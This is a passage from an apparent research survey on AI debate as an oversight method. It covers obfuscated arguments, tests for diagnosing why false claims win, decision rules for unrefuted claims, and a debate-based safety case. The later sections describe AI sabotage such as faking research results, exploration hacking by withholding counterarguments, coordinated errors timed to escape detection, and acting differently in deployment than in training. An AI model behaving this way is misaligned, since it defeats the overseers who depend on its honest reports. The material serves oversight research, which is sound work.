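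In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Some debates were about texts hidden from the judge, and others were about maths, coding, logic and images where the judge could see the whole question. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in which the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. Compared with answering directly, debate helped when there was hidden text but gave mixed results when there wasn't. In those mixed cases, the judge may have already known the answer or not understood the debate, or the debaters may have failed to find the flaw, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

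The experiments with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also hid no text. Debate raised the judges' accuracy, as described earlier, but consultancy did not, with 51% of judgments correct beforehand and 49% afterwards. Among model judges without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate can therefore help even when no text is hidden, but the benefit depends heavily on who is judging.

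### Why obfuscation didn't cause trouble in 2023

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in its debates, although they had occurred in the 2020 physics debates. The two sets of debates used different tasks, which explains much of the contrast.

In the reading debates, a refutation was easy to find, present and check. The average story had about 28,000 characters, which takes perhaps 20 minutes to read. If the dishonest debater claimed that nobody in a story ever mentions the war, the opponent could search the text once and quote the line where somebody does. The judge then had to read only one sentence, which the software had already confirmed was in the story. Over a whole debate, the participants revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

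In the physics debates, no quotation could settle the question, so the honest debater had to locate the faulty step and explain it.

The choice of questions made the relevant evidence even easier to find. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader in an earlier test had answered correctly and that most people with 45 seconds to skim the story had got wrong. They also left out questions that one or two sentences could settle, so the debaters still had to combine several pieces of evidence. But the debates never included questions that careful readers disagreed about, perhaps because the evidence was too scattered or subtle.

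The two studies also had different goals. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano looked for the strongest dishonest strategies, while the dishonest debaters in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study tried to win ordinary debates within a few rounds. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed better strategies. They also note that some kinds of knowledge may have no short explanation, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from many examples. Their debates didn't test this kind of knowledge because each question was about a single story.

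They then went through the wrong verdicts and recorded what had gone wrong in each. The published percentages correspond to 24 wrong debate verdicts, and a verdict could have several causes. Besides the evidence that honest debaters failed to use and the clear arguments that judges missed, which an earlier section described, the causes included:

- The dishonest debater played on a false intuition that the judge already had (7 verdicts).
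- The judge ended the debate after one round (6 verdicts) or immediately after changing sides (2), so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning.
- One side didn't respond to what the other had said (5 verdicts).
- The judge misread the question (4 verdicts), or the question itself was faulty (3).
- The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge (1 verdict).

None of the categories covers an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong but can't locate the flaw. A coder might have put such a case under unused evidence or confusing debates. The 11 verdicts with unused evidence are probably real oversights, however, because the coders could go back to the story and see what the debater should have quoted. That check is possible only when refutations are easy to find. On a hard physics question, the coder might not be able to find the flaw either.

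The number of errors is also small. Even if a perfect coding scheme had found no obfuscation in 24 wrong verdicts, obfuscation could still cause up to about 12% of such errors, at 95% confidence. The finding is good evidence that obfuscation is rare in debates about short texts that can be quoted, but we can infer little from it about other subjects.

The abstract uses "obfuscating" in a different sense. It attributes 52% of wrong verdicts in consultancies to "debaters obfuscating the relevant evidence", meaning that a dishonest consultant withheld a passage the judge needed. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted it. This is a reason to prefer debate to consultancy, but it is unrelated to flaws that neither side can find.

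### Experiments that could not have shown obfuscation

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, so there was no correct answer to compare with the judge's verdict. Its results can show which arguments persuade a judge, but not whether a false claim survived or how common obfuscated arguments were.

The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had correct answers, but the speeches were too short for an argument with hundreds of subclaims. The judges' choices and confidence also don't show whether a wrong verdict came from a belief the judge refused to give up or from a weak reply by the honest debater.

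Guan and Hou's experiment couldn't test obfuscation either, because the models failed at more basic skills. Guan and Hou suggest returning to the question once models can split claims sensibly and give reliable probabilities. The new test would use deep arguments containing flaws hidden by the experimenter.

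## Tests that tell a costly refutation from other causes

When a false claim has won a debate, the organiser can look for the cause by rerunning the debate with one part changed at a time. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method. Some of its parts come from published experiments, most of which didn't involve debate.

The organiser needs the transcript and saved copies of both debaters, and must know that the claim is false. One test also requires knowing where the flaw is. Unless the organiser planted the flaw, someone has to check every step to find it, which may be practical for a small study but not for routine use. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who could do that every time wouldn't need a complicated debate, because a model trained to imitate a person could check both arguments in full.

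Before testing, the organiser should decide how much computation the honest debater may use and how much time the judge may take. Otherwise, almost any refutation could be made to look feasible by allowing more computation or time afterwards. The organiser should also check whether the honest debater pointed out the flaw in the original debate. If it did, the computation needed to find the flaw can't explain why the false claim survived.

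### Reveal where the flaw is

One test is to restart the debate just before the honest debater chose what to attack, and to tell a saved copy of that debater which step is wrong, but not why. The word limits and the judge's time stay the same.

If finding the flaw took more work than the honest debater could do, the debater should usually win once the hint is given. It should also win if it had overlooked a flaw that it could have found, so this test can't separate those two causes. If the judge couldn't follow the refutation, or holds a false belief that other judges share, the hint should make little difference.

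A verdict can also change by chance, so the organiser should rerun the same debates without the hint for comparison. The hint may make the debater sound more certain, and some judges reward any confident, specific accusation. To control for this, the organiser should also run debates in which the opponent of a true argument is told that a harmless step is wrong. If this makes judges reject true arguments almost as often as the real hint makes them reject false ones, the real hint is working by making the debater more persuasive.

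In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tried something similar without a judge. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's model PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as putting words in alphabetical order. The best of five models, GPT-4, correctly identified the first faulty step, or the absence of one, only 53% of the time. But when the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was, it could correct wrong answers and rarely spoiled right ones.

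These were 2023 models, but the result is still a useful warning that a model can miss a flaw that is easy to find. The chains averaged no more than 25 steps, and on four of the five tasks, people without special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. Rerunning a debate with the flaw's location revealed, and with the harmless-step control, is still only a proposal.

### Give the honest debater more computation

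The next test is to give the honest debater two, four and eight times as much computation, up to the agreed budget, with the same judge. Whether the debater names the flaw should be recorded separately from whether it wins, because extra computation may also help it write more persuasively.

Varying the debater's computation budget can help show why a false claim survived. If the debater missed a refutation that was within its budget, it should often find the flaw when it tries again with the same budget. If the argument is obfuscated, the debater can only check steps one at a time. With N steps, one flaw and no clue to its location, the chance of finding the flaw after b checks is b/N. For the argument with 1,024 assertions, that is about 1% after ten checks and about 10% after 100. If the fault lies with the judge, extra computation should hardly affect the verdict.

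More searching also produces more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising correct reasoning when they had to judge every step separately. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 25 checks will wrongly flag a sound argument about 40% of the time. The organiser should therefore run the same search on true arguments.

The purpose of the extra computation also matters. In the coding experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a second consultant to argue for an answer didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate.

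A second model can find a refutation that the honest debater missed. The organiser gives it the same argument and budget, but not the location of the flaw. If it finds the flaw, the refutation was possible within the budget. If it doesn't, the two models may miss the same kinds of flaw, so a model from another developer makes a better second searcher. The organiser has to count every attempt, since ten models that each use the full budget use ten times the budget in total. Finding the flaw doesn't show why the honest debater failed to raise it. The debater may have overlooked it or, as Buhl and colleagues fear, deliberately kept quiet about it.

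### Give the judge more time, or ask other judges

One test is to give judges the same transcript but three times as long to read it. If they failed because the refutation took too long to follow, more of them should reach the right verdict. If they failed because the leaf question, the final point the debate narrows to, was too much work to settle, extra reading time won't help, but a specialist's answer or the result of an experiment will. If the transcript contains no refutation, neither extra time nor an answer to the leaf question should help much.

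An expert may also answer the question without using the debate. Comparing their accuracy with that of other experts who see only the question and the two answers allows for this. Extra time can also do harm. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants' own research made them more confident in wrong answers. The hour-long physics debates by Barnes and colleagues don't settle whether more time helps, because the judges could question the debaters, so the transcripts weren't fixed.

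The organiser can test for judge noise by showing the transcript to nine new judges who don't know the original verdict. If each has a 20% chance of making a random mistake, five or more will be wrong only about 2% of the time. The organiser should leave out the original judge, whose wrong verdict prompted the test.

If most of a group of independent judges reach the wrong verdict, random error is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't prove that the judges share a bias. Nine careful judges may all be wrong because the honest debater never produced a refutation. Copies of one model don't count as independent judges.

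### Ask where the honest debater suspects the flaw

Researchers can ask the honest debater, outside the debate, how likely the argument is to contain a flaw, and then how likely each step is to be the flawed one, supposing there is exactly one. If the argument is obfuscated, the debater should be nearly certain that a flaw exists but divide the probability evenly among the steps. If it found the flaw and the judge didn't accept the refutation, it should put most of the probability on the right step. A debater that missed a refutation that would have fit in the debate may not suspect a flaw at all, or may suspect the wrong step.

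A simple measure is the effective number of suspects,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

where p₁ is the share of suspicion on step 1, and so on. If a debater suspects 100 steps equally, the result is 100. If it puts 50% on one step and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, the result is about 4.

The 2020 physics debates include an informal example. A reader of one of Barnes and Christiano's published arguments noticed that the honest debater gave the same probabilities that anyone would give if they knew only that the claim was false.

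A debater may also spread its suspicion evenly over an argument because it hasn't looked for the flaw, or because it is bad at giving probabilities, like the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment. The organiser should repeat the question after the debater has used its full budget, and also test the debater on arguments with obvious flaws. If its suspicion is spread just as evenly over those arguments, the measure is useless for that model.

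The wording of the question matters too. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt in which a model is told that its answer is wrong and must say where the error began, rather than where it became visible. This distinction is useful, but the model must name exactly one step, so a debater that found 100 steps equally suspect would look as certain as one that knew where the error began.

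Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, allowed for another outcome, where a model detects that its answer is wrong but can't find a faulty step. They tested eight models and found that models located errors more reliably after writing their reasoning as separate steps. An organiser should therefore number the steps before asking about them.

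A debater who knows the right answer may still be unable to locate the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' work even when given a correct solution. A debater may also be more likely to notice a problem when asked directly whether there is one. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), models recognised faulty questions much more often when asked whether the question had a problem than when asked to answer it.

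### What each cause predicts

The table also includes a test that pairs each false argument with a similar true one, which the next part explains.

| Test | Flaw too costly to find | Affordable refutation missed | Refutation too costly to follow or settle | Judge noise | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the flaw's location | honest side usually wins | honest side usually wins | little change | same as a plain rerun | little change |
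| More computation within the budget | flaw rarely found | flaw often found | little change | same as a plain rerun | little change |
| Second model within the budget | flaw rarely found | flaw often found | finds nothing new | finds nothing new | finds nothing new |
| More time or expertise for the judge | little change | little change | more right verdicts | some more right verdicts | helps only if the expert doesn't share the error |
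| New judges, same transcript | mostly wrong | mostly wrong | mostly wrong | mostly right | mostly wrong |
| Matched true argument | usually accepted too | usually accepted too | usually accepted too | usually accepted | accepted too, or wrongly rejected |
| Honest debater's suspicion | certain of a flaw, evenly spread | no suspicion, or on the wrong step | on the right step | usually on the right step | on the right step |

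No single test can show that a flaw went unfound because finding it took too much work. The evidence is strongest when revealing the flaw's location helps, a search within the allowed effort fails, and the debater is certain there is a flaw but suspects every step equally.

A false claim can also survive for more than one reason. If its flaw is hard to find and the refutation is hard to follow, neither revealing the flaw's location nor giving the judge more time will change the verdict on its own. The organiser has to do both to see an effect.

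### Separating a judge's ability from a leaning

A judge who accepts a false claim may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, or may simply accept claims too readily. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of false claims that the judge rejects, and F the share of true claims that the judge wrongly rejects. Then

ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

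leaning: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the judge leans towards accepting.

Suppose two judges each reject 40% of false claims. The first wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.8. The second wrongly rejects 40% of true claims, which gives a d′ of 0. If the first judge stopped leaning towards acceptance, they would reject about 70% of false claims and about 30% of true ones. The second judge can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so becoming stricter would only raise their rejection rate equally for both.

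Debates on false claims alone can't show whether judges can tell true arguments from false ones, because judges could score well just by distrusting long arguments. The organiser therefore needs to pair each false argument with a true one on the same subject, of the same length and form. If d′, which measures how well judges tell the two apart, is low for these pairs but rises when the debaters know where the flaw is, the judges can use a refutation once someone provides it.

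Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how misleading unpaired results can be. They gave 15 models pairs of almost identical medical notes, with an error inserted into one note of each pair. The models saw each note separately and said whether it contained an error. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right about 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below that.

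Many of the same models scored well on F1, a common measure that combines how many errors a model catches with how often the errors it reports are real. A model that reports an error in every note gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data without getting any pair right. Gemma 3-4B came close to this, flagging 94.2% of the faulty notes but clearing only 7.2% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

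Zhang and Beheshti also checked which sentences the models cited. In one English test set, when models flagged both notes in a pair, they cited the incorrect sentence in the faulty note about 70% of the time. In 38% of all such pairs, they cited both that sentence and the matching, correct sentence in the other note. A model can therefore cite the right sentence without distinguishing the incorrect version from the correct one. In a debate, the organiser should count a flaw as found only if the debater gives a correct reason and doesn't make the same accusation against the matched true argument.

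Most of these models were small or are no longer among the strongest. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested on one set, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs.

A change meant to correct a judge's leaning may also affect the judge's ability. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models in 168,000 trials and found that raising their temperature, which controls how random their answers are, changed both ability and leaning. The organiser should therefore measure both again after changing a judge's instructions or settings.

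Judges differ in which errors they tend to make. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the Qwen and Gemini judges tended to accept wrong answers when they saw no debate, while Opus 4.5 tended to reject right ones. The largest effect of debate on Opus 4.5's verdicts was to make the judge accept more right answers. Testing Opus 4.5 only on false claims would have missed this benefit.

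### Knowing that something is wrong and being able to say what

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured a similar difference in the models that write critiques. They trained models to summarise passages, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to describe those flaws. To compare the three skills on one scale, they took two summaries by the same model and measured quality in three ways:

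- For generating, they took the average quality of a single summary.
- For recognising, they took the quality of whichever summary the model itself judged less likely to be flawed.
- For explaining, they had the model criticise both summaries, and people chose the one with the less serious valid criticism.

If a model does better at recognising flaws than at explaining them, it has information about the flaws that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same as models got larger. They also found one for logic puzzles, but explaining gave better results than recognising for addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

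An obfuscated argument would produce the same gap, because the honest debater knows that the claim is false but can't point to the flaw. The gap also has other causes. In the logic puzzles, the critique only had to name one condition that the answer broke, so the model missed a refutation it could have found by checking each condition once. With summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless writer's style without knowing what the writer got wrong. The gap can therefore be used to identify debates that need further tests, but not to establish the cause.

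Later studies have measured parts of these gaps. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), strong models correctly explained about two-thirds of the problems in a set of faulty outputs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems could say whether an answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. The gap between solving and judging appeared in every pairing, including the two where debate didn't help, so it didn't predict whether debate would help.

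Two other measurements did: whether the critic recognised wrong answers better than a judge who saw only the answer, and whether the judge checked the critic's points. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both before relying on debate. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

### An invented example with 60 false wins

In an example with invented numbers, an organiser plants a flaw in each of 200 long arguments and runs a debate on each. The false side wins 60 of the debates. Judges also wrongly reject 32 of the 200 true arguments matched to the flawed ones.

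The judges therefore reject 70% of false claims and 16% of true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.2. Without this slight bias towards acceptance, they would accept about 45 false claims instead of 60, but reject about 45 true ones instead of 32. So the bias accounts for roughly 15 of the false wins, though we can't identify which ones.

The organiser now sorts all 60 debates. From here on, each verdict is the majority of nine new judges.

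1. New judges read the original transcripts and reach the right verdict in 9 cases. The organiser attributes these to judge noise. That leaves 51.
2. The organiser compares those 51 transcripts with the list of planted flaws. The honest debater had correctly explained the flaw in 18 debates but not in the other 33.
3. For the 18, judges get three times as long and a specialist's answer to the leaf question. This corrects 8 verdicts, so the cost of following or settling was the obstacle. In 7 of the other 10, the judges give the same false belief as their reason, which points to systematic error. The last 3 remain unexplained.
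4. For the 33, the organiser reveals the flaw's location and reruns the debate. The honest debater wins 27. The other 6 remain unexplained, perhaps because the refutation was hard to follow as well as hard to find.
5. For the 27, a fresh copy of the honest debater and a second model search for the flaw without the hint, within the agreed budget. They find it in 15 cases, so the honest debater had missed an affordable refutation.
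6. In 9 of the last 12, the honest debater is almost certain that there is a flaw but suspects every step about equally. These are the likely cases of a flaw that was too costly to find. In the other 3, it suspects nothing, and the cause remains unexplained.

| Likely cause | Debates |
|---|---|
| Affordable refutation missed | 15 |
| Flaw too costly to find | 9 |
| Judge noise | 9 |
| Refutation too costly to follow or settle | 8 |
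| Systematic error | 7 |
| Unexplained | 12 |

Nine out of 60 is 15%, but with so few debates the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%. The tests are also imperfect. Suppose we try the step 5 search on flaws we know a debater can expose within the debate's limits, and it finds only 80% of them. The 15 successes in step 5 would then suggest about 19 such flaws, so a debater may also have been able to expose about 4 of the 12 that the search missed.

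The hint in step 4 may also have worked by persuasion. Suppose the organiser flags a harmless step in 33 of the matched true arguments, and judges reject 3 that they would otherwise have accepted. Persuasion may then also explain about 3 of the 27 wins.

If the mistakes of both kinds were all among the nine likely cases, only two cases would remain. If the outcomes of all 12 unexplained debates also depended on flaws that took too much work to find, the total would be 21. More debates would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but correcting these mistakes requires better controls.

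In at least 15 of the 60 debates, a search within the debate's limits found a flaw that the honest debater had missed. Training a better honest debater, or adding a second critic, would address more of the false wins than any other single remedy in the table. However, a debate with two causes may be counted under whichever one the tests detect first, so the order of the tests can change the counts.

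### Planted and natural flaws

These tests are easiest to run with planted flaws, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A sentence inserted into a finished text may not fit its surroundings, and planted flaws are limited to those someone could think of and describe. A natural flaw may be a doubtful assumption that runs through 20 steps, none of them clearly wrong. Even when the flaw starts in one place, such as a misread question, the next few steps may look fine.

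We can't safely assume that planted flaws are always easier to find than natural ones. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries with hard-to-find flaws. Other people, with no time limit, found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, or 45% when they also saw eight critiques written by a model. And some natural flaws are simple, such as the alphabetizing mistakes in the PaLM 2 reasoning that Tyen and colleagues collected.

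Saunders and colleagues also studied ordinary summaries written by a model. People found something to criticise in 54% of them without help and in 78% with help. These figures can't be compared directly with the 27% and 45%, because any criticism counted, not just one particular flaw. Zhang and Beheshti's study of medical notes doesn't settle the question either. All the errors were planted, and each replaced correct information with something wrong, so they didn't test notes that left something out.

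One way to make planted flaws more realistic is to change a step in a long calculation and recalculate everything after it, so that only that step is wrong and the later ones follow from it. Another is to use real arguments, such as withdrawn proofs, whose flaws took experts a long time to discover. These flaws must have been discovered too recently for the models to have learned about them in training.

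To study the difficulty of finding a flaw directly, the organiser can run the factoring debate on a product of two primes that are unknown to both debaters. Larger primes make the flaw harder to find, so the organiser can increase their size and check whether the tests give the expected results. This case is simpler than most real arguments, so the organiser can use it to check the method but not to estimate how often obfuscation occurs elsewhere.

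### When nobody learns the truth

For many important questions, the organiser can't look up the answer when the debate ends, but some answers arrive later, such as the results of a clinical trial that is still running. The organiser can hold debates on these questions now, save the models and transcripts, and run the tests when the answers arrive.

Several of the tests still provide some information if the truth never becomes known. Disagreement among new judges reveals noise. More computation or a second model may find a flaw that people can verify, even if they can't tell whether the overall claim is true. The organiser can also mix arguments with planted flaws into the ordinary ones and count how many of those flaws the debaters catch, although they may catch natural flaws at a different rate.

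Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one model finds verified flaws in 20 arguments and another finds them in 24, with 16 arguments on both lists. If the searches were independent, the estimated number of flawed arguments would be

20 × 24 / 16 = 30

Together the models found 28 flaws, so about two would be missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The true number of missing flaws is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one model to find are usually hard for the other. The estimate is least reliable for obfuscated arguments, because both models are likely to miss their flaws.

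A debater may say that every step of an argument is equally suspect. This is harder to interpret when the organiser doesn't know whether the claim is true, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The organiser should record such a debate as unresolved, because calling it obfuscated would assume the claim is false.

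## Deciding what to accept when no flaw has been found

Recording a debate as unresolved doesn't settle what to do with the claim. Suppose a debater defends a claim with a 1,000-step argument that the opponent hasn't refuted. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends mostly on how many bad steps a flawed argument would contain.

### What 100 clean checks are worth

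Suppose the judge starts by giving the argument a 50% chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument has only one bad step, 100 checks will miss it 90% of the time, while a sound argument always passes. After 100 clean checks, the chance that the argument is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If a flawed argument might contain only one bad step, a judge who checks a tenth of the steps at random and finds no flaw has learned almost nothing. The same result would be nearly conclusive if a flawed argument had 100 bad steps, because the judge would almost certainly have found one.

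| Bad steps in a flawed argument | Chance that 100 checks miss them all | Chance of a flaw after 100 clean checks | Clean checks needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% | 948 |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 254 |
| 100 | about 1 in 68,000 | about 1 in 68,000 | 28 |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds. If s is the chance that the search would have found a flaw had there been one, then

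odds of a flaw after a failed search = odds before × (1 − s)

A failed search for a flaw reduces the odds that one exists by the percentage chance that the search would have found it. If that chance is 10%, even odds fall to 0.9 to 1, or about a 47% chance of a flaw. If the judge recognises a bad step only half the time, the search's chance of success falls to 5%, and the chance of a flaw is still about 49% after the search fails.

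Effort is a poor guide to s. A billion computers could search for a factor of RSA-2048 for years without finding one, and their failure would be almost no evidence that the number is prime.

Usually the judge doesn't know how many bad steps to expect. Suppose half of all flawed arguments have one bad step and half have 100. After 100 clean checks, the chance that the argument is flawed is 31%, and nearly all of that comes from arguments with a single bad step. Spot checks catch careless arguments but tend to miss those carefully built around one bad step, so an organiser who expects deliberate deception should use the first row of the table.

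A debater who understands the subject may do far better than random checks. Barnes, in the discussion of the 2025 post on prover-estimator debate, hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would have known which part of an argument contained the flaw, if it had one. An organiser could estimate s, the chance that a debater finds a flaw if there is one, by planting flaws in copies of the argument. If the debater finds 16 out of 20, s is about 80%. If it then finds nothing in the original, a 50% chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. The true chance is higher if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

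The structure of some arguments guarantees a minimum value of s. In the earlier example with 66 supporting studies out of 99, s is at least 17/66 for each random draw. If the judge checks each study correctly, eleven clean draws lower the probability that the claim is false from 50% to about 4%.

### Three ways to treat an unrefuted claim

The judge can accept a claim unless someone refutes it, reject it unless the debater shows that the argument is robust, or withhold a verdict if the claim is neither refuted nor shown to be robust. To compare these rules, suppose the judge hears 1,000 claims, 600 of them true. Half of the true claims have robust arguments, and half have delicate ones that a single error could overturn. The opponent refutes 300 of the 400 false claims, and the arguments for the other 100 have flaws that nobody can find. For simplicity, the judge never makes a mistake, and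 no false claim passes the test for robustness.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless refuted | 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject unless shown robust | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Withhold if neither | 300 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Under the first rule, one in seven accepted claims is false. That may be acceptable when a project relies on a single claim, but the risk of error grows as it relies on more. If a project relies on 20 accepted claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is about 5%.

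The second rule accepts no false claims, but it also rejects half of the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this loss of true claims necessary in prover-estimator debate, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

That loss also grows when claims depend on each other. If 90% of the true claims in a field have robust arguments, a project that needs 20 of them has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 accepted. The loss is greatest for claims that something contains no mistakes, such as "this program has no security holes". These are often the claims people most want settled before they rely on a system.

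Rejecting a claim can also mislead people into believing the opposite. A delicate argument that a contract has no mistakes gives no reason to believe that it has one. Withholding a verdict avoids this confusion, but it lets a debater block a decision. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation in older protocols as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. A dishonest opponent can also force a draw against a true claim by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

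Someone still has to decide what happens after a draw. If a company releases software unless a debate reveals a problem, withholding a verdict has the same effect as accepting the claim that the software is safe.

The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Of the 400 claims without a verdict in the example, 100 are false. Accepting all of them is worthwhile only if the harm from a false claim is less than three times the benefit from a true one. For the argument with 1,000 steps and a 47% chance of a flaw, the harm would have to be less than about 1.1 times the benefit. Accepting unrefuted claims is therefore easiest to justify when mistakes do little harm and people can correct them later.

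### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an imagined AI company that uses an AI system to do AI research. The main danger it covers is sabotage by the system, such as faking results. The argument is hypothetical, and much of the evidence needed to support it doesn't exist yet.

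The plan has four steps:

1. Choose a setting where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.
2. Train the system through debate, using a protocol in which honest answers earn the most.
3. Obtain evidence that the system isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. Buhl and colleagues call such avoidance exploration hacking. Keeping quiet about a good counterargument is one example.
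4. Keep debating the system's answers and actions during use, and retrain it regularly on the results.

The company then has to defend four claims: that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that a system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, that this share stays small during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Good play may not lead to correct answers when arguments are obfuscated. The company has to prove that debates reach nearly the same answers as an imagined procedure that examines every argument and would therefore expose even flaws that the debaters can't find.

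But the full procedure must also reach the truth, which requires good human input. Random mistakes matter little here, but systematic error must stay below some limit, and any model that stands in for the human judge must imitate people accurately. The company could test both with trial debates on questions that have known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, partly because nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

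### Why single errors must be tolerable

The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, because debate training limits how often the system makes mistakes but not how bad each one is. Let L be the largest loss from any single decision, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the share of errors that remains after training. Dividing the bound that Buhl and colleagues give by T, and leaving out constant factors, gives an average loss per decision of at most about

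L × k/√T + L × ε′

The first term covers the time the system takes to adapt to new conditions and shrinks as retraining continues. The second covers errors that debate fails to correct and never shrinks. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, each term equals 1% of L after a million decisions. That may be acceptable if L is a wasted day of computing, but not if L is the theft of a dangerous model.

Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and that the system coordinates its errors. The company must then show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the system could take before the next reset. A low average error rate gives much weaker protection when errors are coordinated than when they are independent. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions, and the system takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one bad action per run on average.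 If errors were independent, five or more would occur in about 0.4% of runs. A system that coordinated its errors could commit five in every fifth run without exceeding the same average.

The repeated debates on each finished paper protect well against ordinary mistakes. If each debate independently had a 30% chance of catching a false result, at least one of ten debates would catch it 97% of the time. But if the paper contains a flaw that neither debater can find, all ten are likely to miss it for the same reason.

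Low-stakes restrictions may not suit the most dangerous systems. When a single error can be disastrous, retraining afterwards comes too late, and a system could behave well in training and then act differently in use. One of Buhl and colleagues' early ideas is to run debates on many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They hope careful low-stakes use could at least produce research that makes later, more powerful systems safer.

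Their list of open problems is long:

- Debate protocols need to avoid obfuscation, run on realistic computing budgets and do without the stability requirement. They should also catch debaters who use a term inconsistently and cope with systematic human error.
- Researchers need experiments with deeper debates to find out whether training works and how often unstable or obfuscated arguments occur.
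- Nobody knows how serious exploration hacking is or how to rule it out.
- High-stakes use requires protection against rare, coordinated errors.
- It is unclear how far honest answers to questions lead to good behaviour in other tasks.

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for some claims blank in the diagrams of the argument. One claim is that small disturbances to the full procedure wouldn't change its answers. Another, which they call mostly a hunch, is that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong behaviour. They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

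### What the prover's payoff reveals

In prover-estimator debate, the prover's average payoff is one sign of whether training worked. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the payoff falls below a known threshold if the prover can't support its answers with stable arguments that it understands.

The limit on the prover's payoff can be turned around to estimate how often its answers are right. With ρ = 4, d = 2 and the same margin of 1/6,400 as before, a strong enough estimator guarantees that

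share of correct answers ≥ 64 × (average payoff − 1/6,400)

An average payoff of 0.015 would mean that at least 95% of the answers were right. The organiser wouldn't need to know any of the right answers, which makes this attractive for questions that nobody can check.

A low payoff is harder to interpret. In the earlier example with ten subclaims, the honest prover was right but earned only 0.01 on average against a dishonest estimator, because the prover's argument was delicate. The formula would show only that at least 63% of the prover's answers were right.

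A high payoff isn't always a good sign either. In this example, no prover can average more than about 0.0158 against a strong estimator. A measured average of 0.03, if it isn't due to chance, would mean the estimator is giving away reward. The organiser could then no longer infer anything about the prover's accuracy from the payoff. The estimator may be badly trained or deliberately holding back.

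As one check, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the prover fixed and training the estimator further. If the prover's payoff hardly drops, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. This evidence is weak if a better strategy exists but the extra training fails to find it.

The payoff also doesn't reflect errors that the judge shares with the prover, because the judge's answers decide the last round. An average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. A system that is right 95% of the time could be wrong about every question in one subject, if that subject makes up 5% of the training questions. For a company worried about sabotage, that subject might be whether its monitoring software works.

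### Objections to the safety case

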